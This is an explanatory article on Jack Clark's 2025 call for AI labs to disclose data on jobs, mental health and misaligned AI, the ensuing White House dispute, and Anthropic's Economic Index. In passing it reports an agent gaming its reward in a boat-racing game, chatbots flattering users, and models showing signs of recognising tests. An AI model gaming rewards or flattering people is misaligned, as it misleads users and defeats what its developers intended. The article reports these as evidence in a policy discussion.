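# Jack Clark's 2025 call for AI labs to publish data on jobs, mental health and other effects of AI

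## The speech of October 2025 and what it asked for

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and then its head of policy, asked the public to force AI companies, including his own, to disclose more about how their products affect people. He said people who fear for their jobs should make the companies share economic data, and people who worry about mental health and child safety should make them monitor their platforms for harm and share what they find. He said people who worry about AI systems with the wrong goals should make the companies publish details about that problem. Clark made the request near the end of a speech in Berkeley, California, and published the text on 13 October in his newsletter, Import AI, as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025).

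Before he worked in AI, Clark was a journalist who covered computing for outlets such as The Register and Bloomberg Businessweek, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. In 2016 he joined OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and became its policy director. He left in 2020 and helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies, like Google DeepMind, are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. When Clark tells people to "force us", he appears to mean the labs as a group.

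Clark spoke at The Curve, a yearly conference on the large questions about AI, held from 3 to 5 October. In Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025), the organizers, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, promised a hand-picked mix of lab staff, officials, academics, investors and journalists. About 350 people came, according to Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025). The speakers included a labor leader, Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers. Still, Clark described his listeners as an elite, and much of his speech was about people who were not there.

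### Two earlier calls for measurement

Clark had argued for measuring AI's effects before. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), he and Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, proposed that governments build their own capacity to track AI systems' capabilities and effects on society. Their suggested pilot projects included following the spread of AI into economically important tasks, to see how jobs change, and keeping a national record of concrete harms. Governments would do this from outside the companies, without "privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer gets, according to a footnote. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, private money would pay for measurement that served "narrow commercial interests".

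The footnote made sense for the systems they had in mind. A government laboratory can test facial recognition software on a set of photographs, and the US standards institute had already tested more than a hundred products this way. Chatbots are harder to test because most of what matters happens in private conversations. In August 2024, Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, described a "use case information gap" in *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024). Outsiders could probe a chatbot for what it might do, but they had no records of what people did with it. He proposed that users donate their own chat logs, that companies publish summary statistics, and that companies try giving researchers access to logs under safeguards. He explained that companies held back because they had to protect users' privacy, feared that rivals would use the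 outputs to copy their products, and risked researchers finding something embarrassing.

In 2021 Clark wanted governments to study AI from the outside, without seeking companies' data, but by 2025 he wanted the public to pressure companies into releasing it.

### From computing power to a coming crisis

The essay's argument starts with computing power. In 2012 a deep learning system won the ImageNet image recognition contest because its makers used more data and computation than anyone before. AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go followed, then OpenAI's first language models. After a decade of watching capabilities rise with scale, Clark sees no technical obstacle ahead. He adds that the labs are betting on the same view, with tens of billions of dollars going to training infrastructure in 2025 and hundreds of billions expected the year after. Clark is extrapolating from a trend that he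 has watched closely and has a stake in.

Clark next claims that developers do not understand what they are making. He calls these systems "grown" because developers set the starting conditions, run the training and then test the result to find out what they have made. Some of those tests look for situational awareness, meaning behavior that suggests a model recognizes what it is or that it is being tested. Anthropic's published test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, showed a jump in such signs. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram described a chart that Clark posted at the time, on which Sonnet 4.5 scored about 12 percent and Anthropic's Opus model less than 4 percent. Ingram admitted that he could not judge the test. The threefold rise, from a low base, shows that the signs are increasing, but it is a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary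 use.

Clark uses the example of a boat-racing game to explain why people should worry about a system merely because it is hard to understand. In December 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, published a blog post about an AI agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for its score. The agent found a barrel worth many points, drove through it, turned hard, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again, never finishing the race. The agent maximized its reward without malfunctioning, but the reward was a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted.

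Clark says a language model is in the same position when developers train it toward some measure of helpfulness in conversation. He has a friend with manic episodes who turns up announcing that he will sell everything and drive off to a new life. Clark tells him to sleep on it and call tomorrow, but a chatbot is liable to tell him he is absolutely right. Clark goes too far in saying there is no difference between the two cases, since developers keep revising how they train a chatbot while the game's scoring stayed fixed. But the comparison is useful because it ties a technical fault to something ordinary people already worry about. Later in the same newsletter, Clark summarized supporting evidence from a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study, which found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did. People who had talked to a flattering model about a quarrel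 became less willing to resolve it and more convinced that they were right.

Clark's other reason for fear was that AI had begun to help build its successors. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were speeding up the labs' developers and writing parts of the software that would train later models. Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI, and he asked where things would stand in a year or two. A partial answer came in June 2026, when Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now wrote most of the big AI companies' software, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line.

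Clark expects the conversation about AI to move from insiders to the general public, and he expects a crisis. He says a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for measures far more drastic than today's. He therefore argues that the labs should set up a transparency regime beforehand, and build it by listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. He wants them to spend less time explaining cyberweapons and bioweapons to people and more time asking what people are afraid of. He offers little evidence about those fears beyond a relative's nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and a passing reference to polls.

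Clark says there will "surely" be a crisis, but he does not argue for this or explain why the information has to come first. Amodei later gave one reason, that lawmakers can use what labs disclose to aim rules at the risks that turn out to be real. Whittlestone and Clark had made the converse point in 2021, when they warned that surprises lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Early data is also needed even if no crisis comes, because nobody can measure how AI changed employment or mental health without figures from before the change.

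### What "force us" would require

The demands themselves take up six short sentences. By "misaligned" Clark means AI systems whose goals do not match what people want from them.

| The worry | What people should tell the labs, in Clark's words | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "Force us to share economic data" | Which data, and whether they describe the use of AI or its effects on workers |
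| Children's safety and users' mental health | "Force us to monitor for this on our platforms and share data" | What counts as harm, and who may see the results |
| Misaligned systems | "Force us to publish details on this" | How much detail, and when |

Clark doesn't specify a dataset, a recipient, a timetable or a law that would force labs to share the data. Some of this is excusable, because he was speaking at a conference, and if the public is to choose the questions, a lab's head of policy should perhaps not write them in advance. But someone still has to turn each worry into a question that data can answer, and this is difficult for all of his demands.

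On jobs, a lab holds usage data (records or statistics of what people do with its model) but mostly lacks outcome data (measurements of what happens to people, such as layoffs or lower wages). Amodei acknowledged this in 2026, writing that governments "have access to types of data we do not". Requiring a lab to publish its data would therefore show which tasks people give to AI, but not whether anyone lost a job as a result. One also cannot infer the economic effect from how fast the technology improves. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, a March 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Clark explained why he was "relatively bearish on AI-fueled economic growth" despite his confidence in the models. Anthropic later made the demand for data more precise in its June 2026 framework on job displacement, which asked for reporting requirements on AI labs and other firms, including Anthropic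 itself, covering how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforces. It suggested measures such as how intensively people use AI and how productive workers are at different levels of adoption.

Clark's demand for mental health data raises a privacy problem that he does not mention, and this is probably the most serious gap in the speech. To monitor a platform for distress, a company has to examine conversations that its users think of as private. Nicholas had pointed out that people turn to chatbots for medical advice and therapy, and that they may stay away if they fear exposure. He also cautioned that chat logs lack context. For example, a request for help with an email demanding payment could come from a swindler or from someone shy about asking an acquaintance for money. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised a related concern at The Curve. She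 wrote in Second Thoughts' round-up that once companies hold intimate data, governments seek access to it too.

Whittlestone and Clark had warned that without active government involvement, industry could capture the standards for assessing AI and "mark their own work". A lab that monitors its own platform and reports the results comes close to this, even if the law requires it to report, unless an outsider can inspect the method. Reporting rules based on the public's worries also can only cover harms the public has heard of. Nicholas called this the "unknown unknown" problem, and it is one reason he wanted researchers to see how people use chatbots.

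Clark does not say why he wanted labs to be forced to publish when Anthropic could simply publish its own data. The most likely interpretation is that a lab that discloses alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If one company reports how many of its users show signs of a breakdown each week, the headlines will be about that company, and a rival with the same problem but no report will look safer. Disclosure can also help competitors directly. Nicholas cites a team at Berkeley that trained a model on 70,000 conversations ChatGPT users had shared, and reached roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance for $300 in training costs. Five weeks before Clark's essay appeared, Anthropic (2025) used the same reasoning when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on safety disclosures. It said that without a law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back" what they reveal in order to compete.

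This explanation fits damaging figures better than harmless ones. Anthropic had voluntarily published its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work tasks people use Claude for, since February 2025. Compulsion is useful for data of that kind for a different reason, which is that it takes the choice of what to publish away from the lab. Nicholas had warned that companies with broad control over their transparency reports can turn them into marketing. Clark comes close to this point when he says that listening would show "what information gives us all more agency". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of scaring people into regulation that would hurt startups.

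Clark is also vague about who would force the labs to publish data. He came closest to an answer after the conference, when he said he had noticed that AI safety researchers in the Bay Area and people on the hard right both feared AI could badly damage society. He thought they could form a coalition.

### The dispute over the "creature"

Most early readers talked about the imagery. Clark opens with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted that passage in *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) and called the essay remarkable. The Stack, a technology news site, also led with the creature but found the piece "rambling". The Decoder picked out another image,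 a hammer that comes off the factory line and says it is a hammer.

Critics thought the language misleading. Ingram quotes an X user who complained that Clark "unnecessarily mystifies what are fundamentally engineered systems". The user wrote that language models predict the next word from patterns in their training data, and that nobody calls air travel or the stock market mystical just because no single person can predict them. Another user was reminded of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said three years earlier that one of the company's models was sentient.

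The stock market is an odd example to use against Clark, though. People made it, but no one can fully predict how it behaves, and largely for that reason governments require the companies traded on it to disclose a great deal. One can reject Clark's description of AI as a creature and still support his call for disclosure.

A more substantial objection is about responsibility. In *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary on policy language in general that does not name Clark, Brookings warned that human-like terms shift attention away from the people who choose the training data, the objectives and the settings in which a system runs. Clark's prose is open to that criticism when he writes that AI systems "develop more and more complicated goals", as if no one had trained them. The criticism does not apply to his demands, because he wants the public to force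 "us", the companies, to meet them and assigns no duties to the AI systems themselves.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture outright. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy. Clark dismisses this view. He says some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool, but that doesn't answer scholars who hold the view for their own reasons. The two sides are closer on disclosure. Nicholas notes that Narayanan and Kapoor had also called on AI companies to publish transparency reports, with figures on how often users run into harmful content and how well the safeguards work.

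Clark answered one part of the criticism, about sentience, in a preamble to the published text. Someone at the conference had asked whether his case depends on AI systems being truly self-aware, and he replied that this is "not load-bearing at all". He finds it frightening enough that a model's makers can neither fully explain nor predict what it does, whether it has some inner awareness or is only acting like a person. This reply makes his case rest on unpredictability, and it fits awkwardly with his warning, a few paragraphs later, that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real".

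The demand for details about misaligned systems depends on Clark's picture of AI as unpredictable and poorly understood, since developers would have little to publish if they could reliably build the goals they intended. The demands for economic and mental health data depend on it less. The public would have good reason to ask for economic data even if a perfectly predictable program did the work of a million clerks, and a well-understood chatbot would still need watching if it flattered people in the middle of a manic episode.

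## The White House attack and the replies to it

On 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published the essay, David Sacks shared Clark's post about it on X and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company or industry. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening people into accepting rules that would burden its rivals more than itself. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

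The quarrel began before the essay. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, a Bloomberg column (Lee, 2025), described the post as the latest sign of frustration that had been building for months. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, criticized the administration's policy on selling advanced chips to China, and opposed its attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

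### The exchange

Clark replied politely on X, in posts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #138 Part 2*. He said Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, including startups, and had learned from startups that simple rules would help the whole industry if a threshold exempted small companies. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and warned that without such rules AI could end up with the kind of "reactive, restrictive" regulation that nuclear power got. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

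Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, followed with a longer criticism of AI safety organizations in general. He wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He granted that these groups had smart people doing good technical work, but said they hired too many people who thought alike. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, and why funders such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety work, paid for most forecasts of AI progress. He also imagined someone in 1997 studying Google's search method and concluding that it threatened mankind.

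Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disliked Sacks's post but agreed with Krishnan that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise, and that parts of the field had fixed on very early dates for dangerous AI. Mowshowitz conceded less, pointing out that almost nobody had feared search engines in 1997, while many people fear AI. When Krishnan told safety groups to engage with skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, Mowshowitz replied that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of AI systems' research ability, and that Kapoor had hosted a panel at The Curve. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

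Krishnan also asked how often safety organizations were "talking to people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI". Those people chose to use or sell AI and are likely to report its benefits. Clark also called for listening, but to labor groups and religious leaders, who are more likely to speak for people who had no choice in the matter, so a survey of either group alone would mislead.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks answered by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, endorsed the reply. Hoffman wrote back that Sacks plainly hadn't read his post. Sacks also denied targeting Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash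 with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). He noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said the company had chosen to portray itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

On 21 October Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval, listed Anthropic's government work, including a $200 million defense agreement, and said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. Most of the statement aimed to show that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same things, with the main exception being state law.

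### The fight over state laws

Earlier in 2025 the White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, whose backers tried to attach it to the president's One Big Beautiful Bill. The administration argued that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. Amodei objected that it would block state action but set no federal rule. The Senate voted the provision down 99 to 1. Anthropic was then the only major lab to endorse California's SB 53. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

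Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for the states' activity. One company could not have produced the 99–1 vote, and state legislators were writing AI bills on many subjects. California's governor had just vetoed one on children's use of chatbots and another that would have limited automation in ports. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Clark's fears and accused Sacks of lying, could recall Anthropic endorsing only one state bill outright, SB 53. The company had asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, a more demanding California bill of 2024, and still did not formally endorse it. Mowshowitz also wrote that Sacks had praised SB 53 the week before as a possible model for a national law.

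Sacks had a better point about the burden of many different state laws. A company that sells nationwide has to follow all of them, and a startup has fewer lawyers to help it comply. Anthropic agreed that a single federal standard would be preferable, but disagreed with Sacks about what should happen while Congress did nothing. Clark supported a state law in the meantime because, as he told Bloomberg, the federal government "doesn't have a track record of moving particularly quickly".

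### Who gains from the rules

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss than the claim about the states. Many costs of obeying a rule are about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a safety report cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on the report. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, would spend 0.07 percent. A lab also benefits from rules that match what it already does. Anthropic already published safety protocols and the Economic Index, so a law modeled on either would require little new work from Anthropic, while some competitors would have to start from nothing.

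SB 53 addresses much of the first concern by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so a young startup has no compliance costs. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. The threshold helps a company less if it has just grown past it, and such companies may be the most likely to challenge the leading labs. But if fixed costs were the motive for supporting the law, Google, which is far larger than Anthropic, would have had more reason to support it, and Google did not endorse it.

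Several people who disagreed with Clark or competed with him thought he meant what he wrote. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon found it "obvious" that Anthropic's people were sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it. Albergotti (2025) concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

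They are probably right, but this only rebuts the accusation of bad faith. A sincere proposal can still favor the company that makes it, and people tend to find rules reasonable when they already follow them. It is better to judge a rule by how much it burdens each company and what the public gets in return. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI"*, makes this case with restaurants. Large chains cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison makes regulation look slightly better than it should, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But the cost of training limits competition among labs even without regulation.

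Clark's request for data on jobs and mental health would be a poor means of regulatory capture if it came with a threshold like SB 53's, because the labs with the most users would have the most to report and the most to lose from an embarrassing figure. The risk of capture would be greater if regulators adopted Anthropic's own categories for sorting conversations. Rivals would then have to rebuild their systems around a competitor's choices, and the public would see only what those categories can show.

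Other critics believed Anthropic's fear was genuine and thought this made its conduct worse. In a debate that Albergotti reported, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said Anthropic gives everyone else an excuse: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but said it would be better if no one were moving toward superintelligence. Axios asked whether a company can express "appropriate fear" while raising and spending billions to advance the technology, and whether Sacks, who came from technology investing himself, was in a position to complain about regulatory capture.

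Anthropic usually answers that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Clark did not make this argument in the speech. He said only that he felt "a lot of responsibility" for his role and his company's. The criticism is about whether Anthropic should exist in its present form. It does not weaken the case for disclosure, because the public has more reason to demand information from a company when its work is more dangerous.

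### How both sides passed over the request for data

Sacks did not mention Clark's call to "force us" to share data, although it was the only passage in which Clark openly asked for compulsion, and Sacks could have used it as evidence. Krishnan wrote about forecasts, funding and lobbying. Amodei's statement covered SB 53, chips, startups and political bias in AI models, but not employment data or mental health.

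Clark's own replies also moved away from the essay's call for data on AI's effects. He argued for transparency about frontier AI in general and said SB 53 would produce "valuable evidence" for federal rules. His comparison to labels fits a law on safety protocols well enough, because a label gives buyers information about a product. The data the essay had asked for is closer to a health department's records of who fell ill after eating.

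Even admirers of the speech missed its demands for data. Mowshowitz urged his readers to read the whole speech and quoted it at length, but his excerpts stop one paragraph before those demands. He summed up Clark's policy request as having conversations and hearing people's concerns. Lee's column introduced the essay by quoting Clark's words "deeply afraid", which came shortly after Clark called himself an optimist about the technology and about people's ability to align it.

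Axios summarized the essay as arguing that too many people are "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity". Some later reports attributed those words to Clark, but they are Axios's paraphrase. Clark wrote that many people "desperately want to believe" that AI systems are harmless objects, like the clothes on the chair. "Pretending" implies dishonesty, but Clark was describing wishful thinking, except in his remark about paid persuasion. The paraphrase also reduced an essay that ends with a request to listen to a warning about extinction, which was easier to fight over.

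### The dispute in 2026

Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties in early December 2025 to repair relations, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). Sacks stopped being AI czar in March 2026 and went on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, but he kept criticizing Anthropic. In July he said on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from models that anyone can download and modify (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

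In August Amodei replied at length on X. According to Kahn, he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it favored exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, but rejected the idea that only one or a few companies would survive. Sacks answered that any regulatory agency would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He said models would wait for approval while China's developers went ahead. That objection does not apply to disclosure, since a lab that has to publish data can still release its model without waiting for approval.

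By September Sacks was telling CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for ways to slow frontier development together. Sacks told them to slow down without an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought lawsuits and market pressure already disciplined the labs.

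Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring it to get an agency's permission. But someone who sues generally has to show that the product caused the harm, and with a chatbot, much of the evidence is on the company's servers. Sacks's alternative would therefore work better with some of the data Clark had asked for. It does not address Clark's question about jobs, because product liability does little for a clerk whose employer replaces her with software that works as intended.

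The capture argument became more specific in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft defined frontier systems as models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the leading models used about 100 times as much computation as the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This objection is stronger than his original post because a fixed cutoff covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could address it by raising the cutoff or adding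 a revenue test.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too lenient. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its "safety first" approach*, thought the draft read like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its safety concerns. Under the draft, outside evaluators would check the labs' models but could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, though he thought Anthropic's draft had better provisions on company security. His complaint supports the suspicion that a lab will shape rules to suit itself. But it conflicts with Sacks's version of capture, in which Anthropic gains from rules that are too heavy for others, because lenient rules would benefit every frontier lab.

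The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, but not child safety laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists public disclosure and incident reporting among the subjects that states could no longer regulate. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. If Congress passed the draft as leaked, anyone who wanted frontier labs to disclose more about catastrophic risks than the federal law required would have to ask Congress to change it.

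## What labs have published about AI and work

Anthropic was already publishing some job data in its Economic Index, though neither side in the White House dispute said much about such data. The Index partly meets Clark's first demand, if "economic data" means data on AI use. It contains much less about what happens to workers.

### How the Economic Index works

Anthropic built the Index on a tool that it described in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The tool lets researchers study conversations without reading them. For the Index, it works roughly like this:

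1. Anthropic draws a sample of conversations.
2. Claude reads each one and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user is trying to get done.
3. Claude matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's list of occupations and the tasks that make them up.
4. Claude classes the conversation as automation, if the user hands the task over, or augmentation, if the two work on it together.
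5. The system adds up the answers and drops any group with too few users or conversations. Researchers see only the totals.

"Automation" here describes a style of conversation. It covers a single instruction such as "translate this document", and also asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. Having Claude translate a café menu therefore counts as automation even if the owner would never have paid a translator, while a lawyer's clause-by-clause review of a contract with Claude counts as augmentation even if the firm then hires one fewer associate.

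Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 4 million Claude conversations for the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*. Software development accounted for 37.2 percent of use and writing for 10.3 percent. In about 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Augmentation made up 57 percent of conversations and automation 43 percent.

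In September 2025 Anthropic added data on usage by place and on businesses that connect their own software to Claude. In January 2026 it had Claude rate conversations on further points, including how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) took the January report to mean that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. That goes further than the data, since AI could help one worker while a colleague is laid off. Axios also noted that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, though the company also benefits from reassuring findings about jobs.

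The share of augmentation on Claude.ai was 52 percent in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. These figures leave out people who have moved to other products. In June 2026 Anthropic compared ordinary chats and Cowork, its agent for office work, with Claude Code, its coding agent. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one prompt in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the overall difference in Claude's autonomy arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task to Claude Code.

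The June report, the latest in the series, sampled conversations continuously, whereas earlier ones each used a seven-day sample. The continuous data showed that tax questions rose to eight times their usual level on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline. The report also included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent.

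In an Anthropic survey, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more. The survey excluded infrequent users and could not reach people who had lost work to AI but did not use Claude.

### Three outside groups ask their own questions

Anthropic chose the questions for the Index itself. In August 2026 it published the results of a pilot in which three outside groups chose their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford labs used Claude.ai conversations, and METR used Claude Code sessions.

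The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but tended to be productive because it made users clarify what they wanted.

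In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so cheerful users may also have prompted warmer replies.

To find out how much time coding agents save, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared that with the actual time. Newer models appeared to save considerably more time than older ones. METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. This is only partly reassuring, because estimates that are always twice too long would correlate perfectly and still double the apparent speedup. METR and Oxford had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic announced the results.

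The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that might help people break its usage rules. Still, Anthropic had considerable control over the setup. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it picked groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and kept the final say over which data to share. It removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the categories in each study and told the researchers why. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected bad wording had produced misleading results.

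Nobody outside Anthropic could check that judgment, because the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received categories and percentages. Anthropic's own staff do not read the conversations either when they use the tool for research. If a question is badly worded, Claude may sort thousands of conversations wrongly without anyone noticing. Claude also tends to find a problem when researchers ask it to look for one. Anthropic warns that Claude can put ordinary legal guidance under a label such as "uncredentialed legal advice".

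When Anthropic first tested the tool by hand, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit their assigned category. The test covered only conversation topics, and Anthropic says the figure should not be used to support categories that judge Claude's behavior or a user's feelings, which were much of what Oxford was studying.

Anthropic's own researchers revise poorly worded questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because each new batch of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, Anthropic had them practice on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Claude users' conversations.

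The pilot was slow and expensive to run. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published in August. In between, staff helped the groups set up the tool, lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed each study, and employees checked every category by hand. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. It failed to identify anyone, though it linked one category to a popular open source project. Anthropic has not yet decided whether it can expand the program.

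### What a share of conversations can tell us about jobs

The Stanford result is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people or jobs are involved. Over half of 250,000 conversations is more than 125,000, but one heavy user may account for hundreds of them. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic counted about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. That is an average of 1.7 each, though a few people could have had far more.

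Counting people would not show how many jobs were affected either. Someone who asks Claude about a dispute with a landlord has delegated a consequential task, but may not have been able to afford a lawyer anyway. If an accountant gives Claude half her work, the conversation does not show whether her employer later promoted her, dismissed her or left the next vacancy unfilled, though the employer's records might.

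Claude's users are also unlike the workforce. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30 percent of respondents to Anthropic's June survey and a similar share of Claude's usage, but they hold 4 percent of US jobs. The pilot covered only people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. It excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, which are mostly organizations and are the users best placed to change their staffing because of Claude.

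Frequent use also doesn't mean that a task is important. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

### Evidence from payrolls and wages

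Payroll records give more direct evidence of whether AI is affecting people's jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It reports a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work, and it affected the number of jobs more than pay.

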